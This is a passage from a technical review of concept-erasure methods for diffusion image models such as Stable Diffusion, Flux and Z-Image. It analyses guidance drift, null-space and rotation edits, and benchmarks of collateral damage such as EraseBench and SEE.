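so it shifts by (1 − g)d. At g = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the shift is −6.5d. The error is six and a half times as large as the drift and points the other way. It enters at every step of drawing, for every prompt.

If c for the unrelated prompt also shifts by d, the total change is gd + (1 − g)d = d. Guidance amplifies only the part of the drift that the two predictions don't share. An edit could therefore change the weights a lot and do little harm if u and the conditional predictions for unrelated prompts drift together, but nothing in ESD's loss makes them do so.

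### Anchoring the unconditional prediction

Hong and colleagues designed *All but One* to stop this drift. They start from guidance written as a sum of two scores, where a score is the gradient of a log-probability with respect to the noisy image z:

∇log p̂(z | y) = ∇log p(z) + g ∇log p(y | z)

The unconditional score, ∇log p(z), points towards likely images of any kind. The guidance score, ∇log p(y | z), points towards images that show what the prompt y describes. The network estimates these scores as u and c − u, up to a scaling factor. Changing what one prompt means requires changing only the guidance score for that prompt.

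The loss therefore has one part for each score:

‖γ(c − sg(u)) − γ(c₀′ − u₀)‖² + λ‖u − u₀‖²

Here c and u come from the model being trained, and u₀ and c₀′ come from the frozen original. The prediction c₀′ is for a replacement concept, and γ is a guidance factor set to 7.5. The stop-gradient sg(u) is the current value of u, treated as a constant during training.

Without the stop-gradient, if the concept part of the loss required c − u to change by −a, the optimiser could leave c alone and raise u by a. At g = 7.5, this would shift the guided prediction for every other prompt by −6.5a. The stop-gradient prevents this, and the penalty, weighted by λ, limits the drift in u that the shared weights still cause.

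Hong and colleagues derive the penalty from a strict constraint that u must equal u₀ for every noisy image at every step. In practice, the penalty applies only to the noisy images sampled during training, which are all intermediate steps toward a picture of the target or its replacement. Every picture starts from similar noise, so the penalty covers the early steps of generating most pictures. It constrains u much less in the late steps of generating an unrelated picture, such as a landscape.

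In most of their experiments, they start from the original guidance for the target and add only the largest values of a signal computed from a named instruction, instead of copying the whole response to a replacement. Someone who replaces "bubble guns" with "guns", for example, probably doesn't want the war scenes that come with the word "gun". They also train only the final linear layer of each attention layer, so the weights that determine where things go in the picture don't change.

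The clearest evidence that the shared weights matter comes from models trained with λ = 0. Hong and colleagues added noise to real images containing nudity and had such a model denoise them. The nudity disappeared even when the prompt was empty, so the edit had changed u despite the stop-gradient. They call this effect purification and present it as an added benefit.

The main comparison covers several methods of erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not, which suppresses the image network's attention to the concept's name. FID and KID (Kernel Inception Distance, a similar measure) compare each model's images with real photographs, and lower scores are better. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the edited model's pictures of 1,000 random objects with the original model's pictures, generated from the same starting noise, and identical pictures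 score 1.

| Model | Nudity detector's score | SSIM | CLIP score | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | – | 0.2765 | 13.59 | 0.00479 |
| All but One | 0.33 | 0.762 | 0.2762 | 13.19 | 0.00447 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.45 | 0.657 | 0.2756 | 13.68 | 0.00478 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.66 | 0.476 | 0.2732 | 13.78 | 0.00496 |
| SDD | 0.05 | 0.309 | 0.2677 | 14.11 | 0.00499 |
| ESD | 0.04 | 0.231 | 0.2619 | 14.27 | 0.00421 |

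Among the edited models, All but One has the best FID, CLIP score and SSIM. The differences in FID and KID are small, and neither measure is a good test of whether the model stayed the same. ESD has the lowest KID, lower even than the original model's, but its SSIM of 0.231 means its pictures shared little structure with the original's.

Some of All but One's advantage comes from its weaker edit. It roughly halved the nudity score, whereas ESD nearly eliminated it, and an edit that did nothing would have a perfect SSIM. But Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not removed less nudity than All but One and still changed the other pictures more, so a weaker edit can't explain all of the advantage.

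The table also doesn't isolate the anchor's effect, because the choice of layers raised SSIM too. Runs with different values of λ are better evidence for the anchor. As λ rose, SSIM rose and the erasure weakened. A good value seems hard to find, since Hong and colleagues describe λ = 1.5 as already too strong in one comparison but used λ = 5 for the main experiments.

None of the five measures uses images generated from an empty prompt, so the evidence that u stayed fixed is indirect. Even if u is fixed, an edit can still change the conditional predictions for concepts close to the target. When Hong and colleagues tried to erase a painting style, the edit either removed most other styles as well or changed too little to remove the target.

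### Borrowing another model's unconditional prediction

How much does a bad u hurt, if c stays the same? Phunyaphibarn and colleagues tested this by swapping u for another model's. They took image models that other developers had fine-tuned to accept new kinds of input, and whose unconditional images had become poor. They attribute the decline to the small share of training examples without a condition, and to the difficulty of modelling all images at once. At each step of drawing, they kept c from the fine-tuned model and took u from the model it was based on:

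u_base + g(c − u_base)

The swap needs no training, and the weights that compute c don't change, so any improvement has to come from the better u.

Zero-1-to-3 draws an object from a new angle, given one picture of it. Replacing its unconditional output with that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced its average LPIPS distance from the true view (a measure of how different two images look) from 0.182 to 0.163. The same replacement lowered the FID of Versatile Diffusion, which draws variations on a picture, from 8.38 to 6.68. Using the unconditional output of PixArt-α instead, which is not the base model and has a different architecture, lowered Versatile Diffusion's FID to 6.29.

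The swap doesn't always help. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues also fine-tuned a model themselves on three image collections. FID improved from 17.12 to 14.51 on one and from 18.31 to 17.67 on another, but on Caltech101, which is less than a tenth the size of the others, it worsened slightly, from 24.05 to 24.15. They suggest that training was long enough to fit both predictions to such a small collection. The swap also helps less with add-on networks such as ControlNet, which damage u less.

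The fine-tuning in these experiments trained the models for new tasks, often in several long stages. It was not a safety edit like concept erasure, which usually takes at most about a thousand steps on a single concept. The experiments therefore show that damage to u can spoil conditional images, but they don't measure how much an erasure damages u.

These experiments do suggest that a developer could hold the unconditional prediction u exactly fixed by running the original model for u and the edited model for the conditional prediction c. This would require memory for two models. It would also make sense only on the developer's own servers, because anyone who receives the original weights can use them for c as well. Any damage the edit did to the conditional predictions for other prompts would remain.

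### Changing the unconditional prediction on purpose

An edit that leaves the unconditional output u unchanged can fail when people use the model to alter existing pictures. Someone can supply a picture of Pikachu with the instruction "Add sunglasses". Because the text doesn't name Pikachu, a model trained to respond differently to the name will still draw Pikachu in sunglasses. *ACE* (Anti-Editing Concept Erasure; Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing u, which enters the guided prediction whatever the text is.

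They keep ESD's loss for c and add another loss that trains u to match

u₀ + η(c₀ − u₀)

where c₀ is the original prediction for "Pikachu". This moves u towards Pikachu, which looks backwards until one remembers that guidance subtracts u. The drift is d = η(c₀ − u₀), so at g = 7.5 the guided prediction for every prompt shifts by −6.5η(c₀ − u₀), away from Pikachu. The amplification that Hong and colleagues try to prevent does the work here.

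The shift changes sign at g = 1. Below that, it moves images towards the target, and at g = 0 the model samples from the altered u itself. Wang and colleagues warn that their method makes the target more likely to appear in unconditional images. Pushing every image away from Pikachu could also harm similar characters, so they add two protections. A penalty keeps the conditional predictions for a list of related characters close to the original model's, and the training target for u includes a correction that subtracts the direction of a randomly chosen related character.

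In the editing test, the CLIP score between the altered pictures and the erased character's name was 0.308 for the original model, 0.306 for ESD and 0.274 for ACE. ACE scored 0.303 with other characters, so ordinary edits still worked. But its protection is only partial, since it scored 0.274 when a picture of the erased character was already there, far above the 0.175 it scored when a prompt asked outright for that character.

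Deliberately changing u did surprisingly little harm to pictures made from ordinary prompts. For pictures of other characters, the CLIP score was 0.301 for the original model, 0.295 for ACE and 0.276 for ESD. In a separate comparison, adding the loss on u to ESD, without either protection, raised this score from 0.246 to 0.283. ACE did still change the pictures. Their average LPIPS distance from the original model's was 0.196, compared with 0.255 for ESD and 0.107 for SPM, which trains a small adapter.

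A developer therefore has to decide whether to keep u fixed. The anchor in All but One, for example, protects other pictures but hinders purification with an empty prompt.

### Models without a separate text path

Newer image models have no cross-attention layers to train. They process text tokens and image tokens together, and every token can attend to every other. In the dual-stream blocks of Flux, text and image tokens still have their own query, key and value matrices. Single-stream models such as Z-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0 use the same matrices for both. (All of these models predict a velocity, the direction from noise to image, instead of the noise itself, but erasure losses carry over with little change.)

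Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Z-Erase* that ordinary erasure training destroys a single-stream model. Even when they trained the attention matrices of just one layer, Z-Image's pictures broke down into noise and severe artefacts. The same matrix computes attention keys for the word "nude" and for every patch of the image, so changing it for the word also changes it for the whole picture. Training the feed-forward layers instead had almost no effect on the target concept.

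An edit can leave the weights unchanged by finding the target's token in the prompt and setting the attention paid to it to zero. It can't affect a prompt that lacks the token, so a misspelling such as "Eiffle" evades it.

Jiang and colleagues use a gate in place of the missing text path. They learn an update ΔW for each attention matrix W, then send text tokens through W + ΔW and leave image tokens going through W. With this gate, older methods such as ESD no longer make the model collapse.

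The gate protects the matrices that image tokens pass through, but the image tokens still change because they attend to text tokens that the edit has altered. The empty prompt also reaches the network as text, so the update can shift u too. Jiang and colleagues therefore penalize any change in the empty-prompt prediction, as All but One does, and add a similar penalty for a list of concepts to keep.

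The weight on these penalties changes during training, with the aim of making each step erase as much as possible while raising the preservation loss by no more than a small tolerance. The weight goes up if the loss rises too fast and comes down otherwise. To first order, this limits the total rise to about the number of steps times the learning rate times the tolerance, which is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.001 with the paper's main settings. The limit assumes that every step stays within the tolerance, but training corrects the weight only after the loss has risen. The limit also applies to an average over the chosen concepts, so a single concept could change more.

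*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same balancing scheme on Flux.1 dev. It needs no gate, because it can train the text tokens' own query and key matrices in the dual-stream blocks. Its preservation loss covers chosen concepts but has no term for the empty prompt. That omission probably matters less than it would in Stable Diffusion, because Flux.1 dev normally takes the guidance factor as an input and runs once per step, without subtracting a separate unconditional output u.

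Both teams edited models to erase nudity and counted exposed body parts in images generated from the same 4,703 I2P prompts. They measured FID and CLIP scores on 10,000 everyday captions. The table includes Unified Concept Editing, the closed-form edit.

| Model | Edit | Body parts detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image Turbo | None | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| | ESD-x, with the gate | 381 | 31.44 | 27.65 |
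| | Unified Concept Editing | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| | Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |
| Flux.1 dev | None | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| | ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| | Unified Concept Editing | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| | EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 |

Both new methods removed roughly three-quarters of the detections with almost no change in FID. Much of that stability in FID comes from the preservation loss. Without it, Z-Erase left 148 detections instead of 161, but its FID rose to 30.04. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the empty-prompt anchor separately from the penalty on chosen concepts, so their results don't show how much the anchor contributes. On HunyuanImage-3.0, Z-Erase cut detections from 628 to 145, and FID rose from 23.1 to 23.6.

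Erasure still trades off against preservation. When Fan and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, they got 236 detections and an FID of 21.43. At 0.2, the highest tolerance they tried, they got 160 detections and an FID of 22.83. The choice of concepts to preserve also mattered. By default, a language model picks concepts that could plausibly replace the target in the prompt. Using random nouns instead left the erasure about as strong, at 186 detections, but raised FID from 21.67 to 22.68, most of the way to the 23.08 they got with no concepts to preserve.

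Fan and colleagues also applied their method to Open-Sora, a video model, where an erased concept can return partway through a clip. They trained the model to keep the concept out of the first frame, then extended the erasure and preservation losses to the whole clip. On detailed prompts describing nudity, the share of frames with detected nudity fell from 58.56% to 17.29%, while the share of videos with real movement hardly changed (57.64% before, 55.83% after). Nudity appeared later in 7.18% of the videos that began without it, compared with 23.57% when training covered only the first frame.

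Jiang and colleagues erased celebrities from Z-Image Turbo with an edit that harmed neighbouring concepts more than its results on everyday captions suggest. The edit had an explicit anchor on the empty prompt and a gate that kept the update away from every image token. FID on everyday captions rose only from 26.33 to 27.83. CLIP scores for how recognisable the faces were fell from 33.91 to 23.52 for the 50 erased people, but they also fell from 32.24 to 28.34 for 50 people whom the edit was supposed to preserve.

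## Experiments with null-space and orthogonal edits in image models

Closed-form edits calculate a model's new weights from a formula and can hold chosen outputs exactly fixed, whereas a training loss can only discourage changes to them. Since 2023, several teams have built such edits for image models, mostly for the cross-attention matrices. Their experiments test how far protecting a list of concepts also protects unlisted ones. One method also explicitly protects the empty prompt.

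### How one erasure disturbs its neighbours

Most of these methods build on Unified Concept Editing (UCE), released as a preprint in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024. UCE gives the target concept the value of a replacement, called an anchor, such as "dog" for Snoopy. It protects other concepts only with a soft penalty.

Zhang and colleagues show how these two aims conflict. For a single target with text vector c, UCE's update is

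Δ = (v′ − W₀c)cᵀN⁻¹, with N = ccᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ

where v′ is the anchor's value and the columns of C₀ are the protected text vectors. Whatever vector Δ acts on, the result lies along v′ − W₀c, the line from Snoopy's old value to the value for "dog". A protected vector p therefore shifts along the same line, and its shift is cᵀN⁻¹p / cᵀN⁻¹c times the target's. If Mickey's vector overlaps with Snoopy's in this measure, erasing Snoopy also moves Mickey.

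With more targets, more of these shifts fall on the same protected concepts. A target vector at right angles to all the protected ones doesn't disturb them, so the proof in *SPEED* that UCE's damage to protected outputs always has a lower bound above zero can't hold in general. But the vectors of related concepts overlap, and the damage grew quickly in an experiment that erased celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the unedited model's pictures of 100 other celebrities, a face detector recognised the right person 89.7% of the time. This fell to 71.2% after UCE had erased 10 people, 31.9% after 50 and 20.9% after 100.

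### Choosing what to protect

SPEED replaces the soft penalty with a null-space projector, so a longer protected list leaves less room for the edit. SPEED therefore starts from a long list and shortens it for each target. For cartoon characters, the list has 1,352 fictional characters with widely read Wikipedia pages, and for painters it has 1,734 artistic styles.

SPEED first computes the plain update, which would erase the target without protecting anything else, and measures how far it would move each concept on the list. It then protects only the concepts that would move more than average. This filter is a sensible shortcut, but the final update differs from the plain one and can move concepts that the filter dropped. Take the target key (1, 0.1) and the candidates (1, 0) and (0, 1). The plain update moves (1, 0) about ten times as far as (0, 1), so the filter keeps only (1, 0). A projected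 update that fully reaches the target then moves (0, 1) about 100 times as far as the plain update would have. SPEED's penalty on the size of the update prevents such a jump but weakens the edit.

Next, SPEED adds ten slightly altered copies of each remaining concept and filters those too. It alters them only along the direction to which the matrix W responds least, so each copy keeps roughly the same meaning for the image network. Random noise would produce many meaningless vectors, and protecting those would needlessly use up free directions.

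SPEED's last step imposes an equality constraint, (ΔP)C₂ = 0, where C₂ contains the vectors of the start marker and the empty prompt. The solution still has an exact formula. This step bears directly on the unconditional prior because the edit must leave the output for the empty prompt unchanged, whichever other concepts the filter drops.

The proof in *SPEED* covers the unconditional prediction u only if C₂ spans all 77 of the empty prompt's vectors. The paper represents each concept by one combined vector and doesn't specify how many it uses for the empty prompt, so it's unclear whether u stays completely fixed. The paper also reports no images generated without a prompt.

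When the target is nudity, the empty prompt is both the anchor and the only protected concept. The matrix in the formula is then singular, so SPEED adds a multiple of the identity to make it invertible. The projector still protects the empty prompt's vector, but the constraint on the start marker now holds only approximately.

*SPEED* tested the steps one at a time while erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID figures compare images generated before and after the edit.

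| Version | CLIP score for Van Gogh | Average FID for four other painters | FID for everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection alone | 27.20 | 50.43 | 26.33 |
| With the equality constraint | 27.20 | 48.17 | 24.95 |
| With the filter as well | 26.68 | 38.02 | 20.57 |
| With the altered copies as well | 26.29 | 29.35 | 20.36 |

The equality constraint helped, but the choice of protected concepts mattered much more. Either u had drifted little, or most of the damage came through the conditional predictions for the other painters. SPEED edits only the value matrices. Editing the key matrices as well did not erase Van Gogh any better (26.24), and it raised the FID for Monet from 16.85 to 28.65.

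SPEED's advantage over UCE is modest for one target and grows with the number of targets. When only Snoopy was erased, the FID for Pikachu was 16.81 with SPEED and 19.06 with UCE. When Mickey and SpongeBob were erased too, it was 21.40 with SPEED and 29.20 with UCE. On everyday captions, adding those two targets raised the FID from 19.95 to 24.99 with SPEED and from 22.18 to 28.71 with UCE. SPEED's CLIP score for Snoopy stayed at about 23.5, well above the lowest in the comparison (18.2), but human judges considered Snoopy erased in 98.2% of a sample of SPEED's images.

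SPEED's algebraic guarantee does not seem to carry over fully to whole pictures. After Snoopy was erased, images of Mickey Mouse had an FID of 23.41, rather than the 0 expected for a protected character. Mickey is almost certainly on the Wikipedia list and close enough to Snoopy to pass the filter, so he should have been protected. Two approximations could explain the change. SPEED treats eigenvalues below 0.1 as zero in these tests, and it protects a single vector for "Mickey", while the test prompts use the name in 80 different phrases.

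### Two further uses of the null space

Two unrelated methods are called ACE. Anti-Editing Concept Erasure changes u on purpose. *ACE: Concept Editing in Diffusion Models without Performance Degradation* (Ruipeng Wang and colleagues) instead projects the weight update onto the null space of ordinary prompts and adds a step called cross null-space projection.

The attention layer combines the outputs of the two edited matrices with the image's features, so any remnant of an unsafe prompt can mix with the ordinary text around it. The extra step addresses this by changing the output that the key matrix should give for an unsafe prompt. It removes the part of that output that lies in the span of the value matrix's outputs for ordinary prompts. It does the same with the two matrices swapped. The published solution uses the inverse of the projector, but that inverse doesn't exist if the projector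 removes any direction, so a working version needs a substitute such as a pseudoinverse.

Ruipeng Wang and colleagues erased 1,000 unsafe concepts in experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The share of images with nudity fell from 14% to 2%, the same as with UCE. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.43 to 29.20, compared with 22.10 for UCE. FID on the same captions, apparently measured against real photographs, rose from 14.37 to 47.36, compared with 69.17 for UCE. The null space limited the damage, but the team describes the edited model's images as indistinguishable from the original's, which is hard to reconcile with an FID more than three times as high.

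Zhang and colleagues' double projection adds a way to choose the anchor. The editor names several safe concepts, and the method uses the point in their span closest to the target. A closer anchor requires a smaller update. A second projection then confines the update to the null space of the protected concepts.

In one test on FLUX, the team erased "church". A classifier still recognised a church in 12% of the images when "factory" was the only safe concept, and in 3% when "tower" was added. In the main experiments, the team erased one of ten objects, or one of five painters' styles, at a time. Each target had a single anchor, the same one as for UCE, so the first projection could not affect the choice of anchor. These experiments therefore mostly test a null-space constraint against a soft penalty.

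| Test | Target still recognised, UCE | Target still recognised, double projection | Accuracy lost on the others, UCE | Accuracy lost on the others, double projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10.5% | 0.7% | 5.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Objects, FLUX | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Styles, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

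(The paper's text gives UCE's loss on the other objects in FLUX as 23.9%, but in its table that is the figure for the erased objects.)

Part of UCE's weakness comes from its code, which edits only the last token of a name. For "golf ball" it replaces "ball" with "sphere", and the model still draws a golf ball for "golf sphere". In one such case, editing every token reduced UCE's loss on the other objects from 20.8 to 16.2 points, compared with a loss of 3.3 points for double projection.

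Double projection still loses some accuracy on the other concepts, even though its update is exactly zero on their vectors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which makes each word's vector depend on its position and context, so the vectors in a full prompt differ from the protected ones. In FLUX they instead edited the embedding layer, before position and context affect the vectors, and the loss was smaller. UCE's loss was also smaller there, which suggests that the loss depends on where the edit is made, or on the model, as well as on the constraint.

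### Rotating the weights

All these methods add an update to the old weights. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix P, so that W becomes PW. This rotates or reflects the outputs without changing their lengths or the angles between them.

The idea came from an experiment with the prompt "cat". Halving the weights barely changed the cat. A small rotation shared by the whole layer changed what the model drew, and separate rotations for each column of the weight matrix ruined the image. Sun and colleagues conclude from a few pictures of this one concept that the direction of the weights encodes a concept's meaning, and that the angles between columns encode the model's general ability to draw.

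The method rotates the space spanned by the targets' outputs towards the space spanned by the anchors' outputs, with a soft penalty on changes to protected outputs. The best rotation has an exact formula, P = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of a matrix M that combines the erasure and protection terms.

A rotation preserves the distances between all outputs, which limits what it can erase. If P doesn't move the output for "dog", the output for "Snoopy" must stay the same distance from it, so the edit can't make the two coincide. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model may draw something in between instead of the anchor.

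The fixed angles don't guarantee that other pictures stay the same, either. The method edits only the key matrices, which rotates the attention keys but not the image queries they are compared with, so it changes how well the two match. Protecting other pictures therefore depends on the soft penalty, as in UCE. The method has no separate constraint for the empty prompt.

Sun and colleagues also erased ten everyday objects, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 13.5% of images with UCE, 12.8% with SPEED and 2.7% with the rotation. Accuracy on the other nine objects was between 98.4% and 98.6% for all three methods, compared with 98.6% for the unedited model. The test used prompts as simple as "a photo of the truck" and had only ten possible answers, so it could hardly have detected subtler damage.

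### Sparing what the target shares with other concepts

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) presents the newest of these methods, CARE (Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure). CARE leaves the weights unchanged and edits the outputs of the value matrices while the model generates an image. It builds on an earlier method, AdaVD, which removes the part of each token's value vector v that lies along the target's value vector t. A gate applies the edit only where v and t point in similar directions.

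The trouble with AdaVD is that t also contains features that the target shares with other concepts. Bruce Lee's vector, for example, includes whatever makes a picture show a human face. CARE records the value vectors of a few concepts to keep, six by default, as the rows of a matrix B, and replaces t by

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

where M is the number of kept concepts. This shrinks the parts of t that are prominent in the kept concepts. When γ is very large, d points along t and the method reduces to AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, only the part of t outside the span of the kept vectors remains.

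Suppose the target's vector t is (1, 1) and the only kept vector is (1, 0). With the gate fully open, AdaVD changes the kept vector by (−0.5, −0.5). At γ = 0.5, CARE changes it by (−0.1, −0.3). But AdaVD reduces the target's vector to zero, while CARE turns it into (0.6, −0.2), so some of what it shared with the kept concept remains.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE erased Snoopy slightly more thoroughly than AdaVD (CLIP score 19.42 against 20.28) and changed Mickey pictures less (FID 4.43 against 5.72). When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob together, CARE changed Dog pictures less than AdaVD did (FID 2.27 against 2.79) but erased Mickey less thoroughly (CLIP score 22.56 against 19.73).

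Both methods changed Mickey far less than SPEED, which had an FID of 23.41. The two studies used slightly different sampling settings, but their results for Concept Ablation, which both tested, were close (an FID for Mickey of 37.08 in one and 38.44 in the other). The difference from SPEED is therefore probably real. The gate is a likely reason, because it largely switches the edit off for prompts unlike the target. CARE also skips the start marker, and a developer could leave the edit out of the run that computes u. But, as with SAeUron, anyone who has the weights can leave the edit out altogether.

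Choosing which concepts to keep involves the same conflict that null-space methods face. When Upman and colleagues kept concepts closely related to Bruce Lee, erasure weakened (a CLIP score of 22.88 instead of 17.19), and the FID for another celebrity rose from 6.53 to 9.98. The edit is also sensitive to γ. At 0.20 it erased Bruce Lee, but at 0.10 his score was 30.01, almost the same as without the edit.

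### The same test in two laboratories

Two teams ran the same celebrity test on UCE and SPEED. Sun and colleagues, who also tested the rotation, followed the set-up from *SPEED*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same face detector and 100 celebrities to keep. Both teams' results are below, with recognition rates in per cent and FID on everyday captions.

| People erased | Method | Erased people recognised (Sun and colleagues) | Others recognised (Sun and colleagues) | FID (Sun and colleagues) | Erased people recognised (*SPEED*) | Others recognised (*SPEED*) | FID (*SPEED*) |
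|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unedited | 94–99 | 97.5 | – | 90–93 | 89.7 | – |
| 10 | UCE | 2.5 | 90.9 | 17.4 | 0.2 | 71.2 | 83.8 |
| 10 | SPEED | 3.2 | 96.5 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| 10 | Rotation | 0.6 | 96.9 | 11.2 | – | – | – |
| 50 | UCE | 38.9 | 88.3 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 209.9 |
| 50 | SPEED | 4.0 | 95.1 | 16.2 | 3.5 | 88.5 | 39.2 |
| 50 | Rotation | 2.7 | 95.9 | 16.0 | – | – | – |
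| 100 | UCE | 58.7 | 76.8 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 185.5 |
| 100 | SPEED | 5.2 | 92.7 | 18.4 | 5.9 | 85.5 | 45.0 |
| 100 | Rotation | 3.4 | 94.4 | 18.3 | – | – | – |

A rival team's test of SPEED gave results similar to SPEED's own. After 100 celebrities were erased, recognition of the others fell by 4.1 points in SPEED's test and by 4.8 points in the rival team's. The results for UCE differed widely. In one laboratory it erased all 100 targets and severely damaged the model, while in the other it left most of the targets recognisable and did much less harm. Different weights on erasure and protection could produce both outcomes, so a single baseline score for UCE is hard to interpret without its settings. The two tests' FID scores aren't comparable, because FID depends on the number of images.

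The other three methods don't fit into this table. The null-space ACE study erased 1,000 concepts and used a different reference for FID. Double projection erased one concept at a time and was not tested on everyday captions. CARE's main comparison is with AdaVD and includes neither UCE nor SPEED.

In all five studies, the team that proposed the method also ran the comparison that favoured it. The test concepts were often ones that the edit explicitly protected. In the celebrity test, the 100 "other" people are the people on the protected list, so the recognition rates measure how well the edit preserves those people in new phrases, but not how it affects the thousands of people who weren't listed.

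Everyday captions come closer to such a test, and there the damage grew with the number of targets. SPEED's FID rose from 30.0 after 10 erasures to 45.0 after 100. The rotation's FID also rose, even though Sun and colleagues built part of its protected set from the caption collection they used for scoring. Removing that part raised the FID after 100 erasures from 18.33 to 22.76 but hardly changed recognition of the other celebrities (94.4% to 94.3%), so protecting the captions mostly improved the score on captions.

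Zhang and colleagues checked this more directly by erasing "cassette player" from FLUX and testing seven kinds of object outside their ten usual categories, from elephants to beer bottles. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points with double projection and by 4.4 with UCE. It fell most for volleyballs, from 39% to 35% with double projection and to 26% with UCE. Accuracy for loudspeakers, the object most similar to a cassette player, rose by 2 or 3 points with both methods, so differences of that size may be noise.

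## Benchmarks of collateral damage in image models

Since 2025, researchers with no erasure method of their own to promote have published benchmarks that compare many methods and test concepts close to the erased one. These benchmarks show more damage than caption scores do, but the amount varies widely between benchmarks.

### What everyday captions miss

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased five of ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once and tested the other five. When they used Concept Ablation for the erasure, scores on everyday captions changed only slightly, with FID rising from 16.1 to 16.6 and the CLIP score falling from 26.4 to 25.8. But for the five objects that the edit should have kept, the share of pictures in which a classifier had the requested object among its top five guesses fell from 97.6% to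 66.5%.

Average caption scores barely reflect such losses because the prompts rarely mention the affected concepts. If 1% of the captions mention an animal that resembles the target, and the edit lowers the CLIP score of each of those images by 10 points, a severe loss, the average falls by only 0.1. FID doesn't compare images with their prompts, so a model that draws a horse whenever someone asks for a donkey could still get a good FID.

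FID can improve even when an edit damages concepts similar to the erased one. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) erased 79 everyday objects one at a time and compared the edited models' images with ordinary photographs. ESD improved the FID from 42.85 to 34.81. But when the prompt named an object similar to the erased one, the share of images that showed the named object fell from 94.5% to 74.6%. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticises most benchmarks for testing erasure much more thoroughly than they test whether similar concepts survive.

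### EraseBench

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts developed largely at Google. For each target it lists paraphrases, which the edit should also remove, and related concepts, which it should keep. There are four kinds of relation:

- visual similarity, such as cat and tiger
- similar artistic style, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
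- membership of the same narrow category, such as goldfish and guppy
- pairs that people usually mention together, such as lock and key

Each concept has at least ten prompts, from "A tiger." to long descriptions of a scene, and the model generates ten images for each prompt. CLIP then classifies whether each image shows the concept.

Amara and colleagues tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. MACE trains a small adapter for each target and merges the adapters with a formula. Receler and AdvUnlearn train the model against prompts designed to bring the target back. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept. Its first column covers the targets in the visual-similarity group.

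| Method | Target | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

UCE hardly reduced the model's ability to draw similar objects, but the edited model still drew the target 41.8% of the time when prompted by name and 68.3% of the time when prompted with a paraphrase. UCE therefore did less collateral damage partly because its edit was weak. But a weaker edit doesn't always do less damage. ESD left three times as much of the target as Receler did and harmed similar objects just as much.

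UCE's pictures of related concepts were also worse than its accuracy suggests. Amara and colleagues scored visible distortions in them using a model trained on human ratings, which gives cleaner images higher scores. Erasing "cat" with UCE lowered the score from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly below the scores for MACE and AdvUnlearn. For three other targets, UCE lowered the score by between 6 and 10 points, less than the other two methods did. Eleven people from the team's own institution compared pairs of images and also preferred the unedited model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion.

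Adding neighbouring concepts to the protected set helped only partly. When the team erased "cat" and protected "tiger" and "panther", those animals kept more of their shape, but distortions remained. As the protected list grew, the model gradually began generating cats again. Protecting unrelated concepts such as "house" and "boat" did not prevent the distortions. The evidence comes from example images, so it doesn't show how large the trade-off is.

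### SEE

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built the SEE benchmark from the same 79 objects as EMMA. Each object appears alone and with every combination of up to three attributes (size, colour and material), as in "small red wooden car". That makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. They tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four images per prompt. Four of the methods are also in EraseBench. The other two are SPM and RECE, which extends UCE by searching for text vectors that still produce the target and removing those too.

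The unedited model's accuracy on the concepts to be kept was 92.2%. It fell to 66.9% with UCE and to between 53.3% and 57.6% with the other five methods. The target and its variants still appeared in 23% to 34% of images. Results for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were similar.

Saha and colleagues found that accuracy was lower for concepts closer to the erased one, whether they measured distance by the similarity of the text vectors or by the number of attributes that would have to change. When they erased "cup", accuracy on "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Erasure sometimes damaged distant concepts too. In one example, erasing "large bed" left the models unable to draw a red clock.

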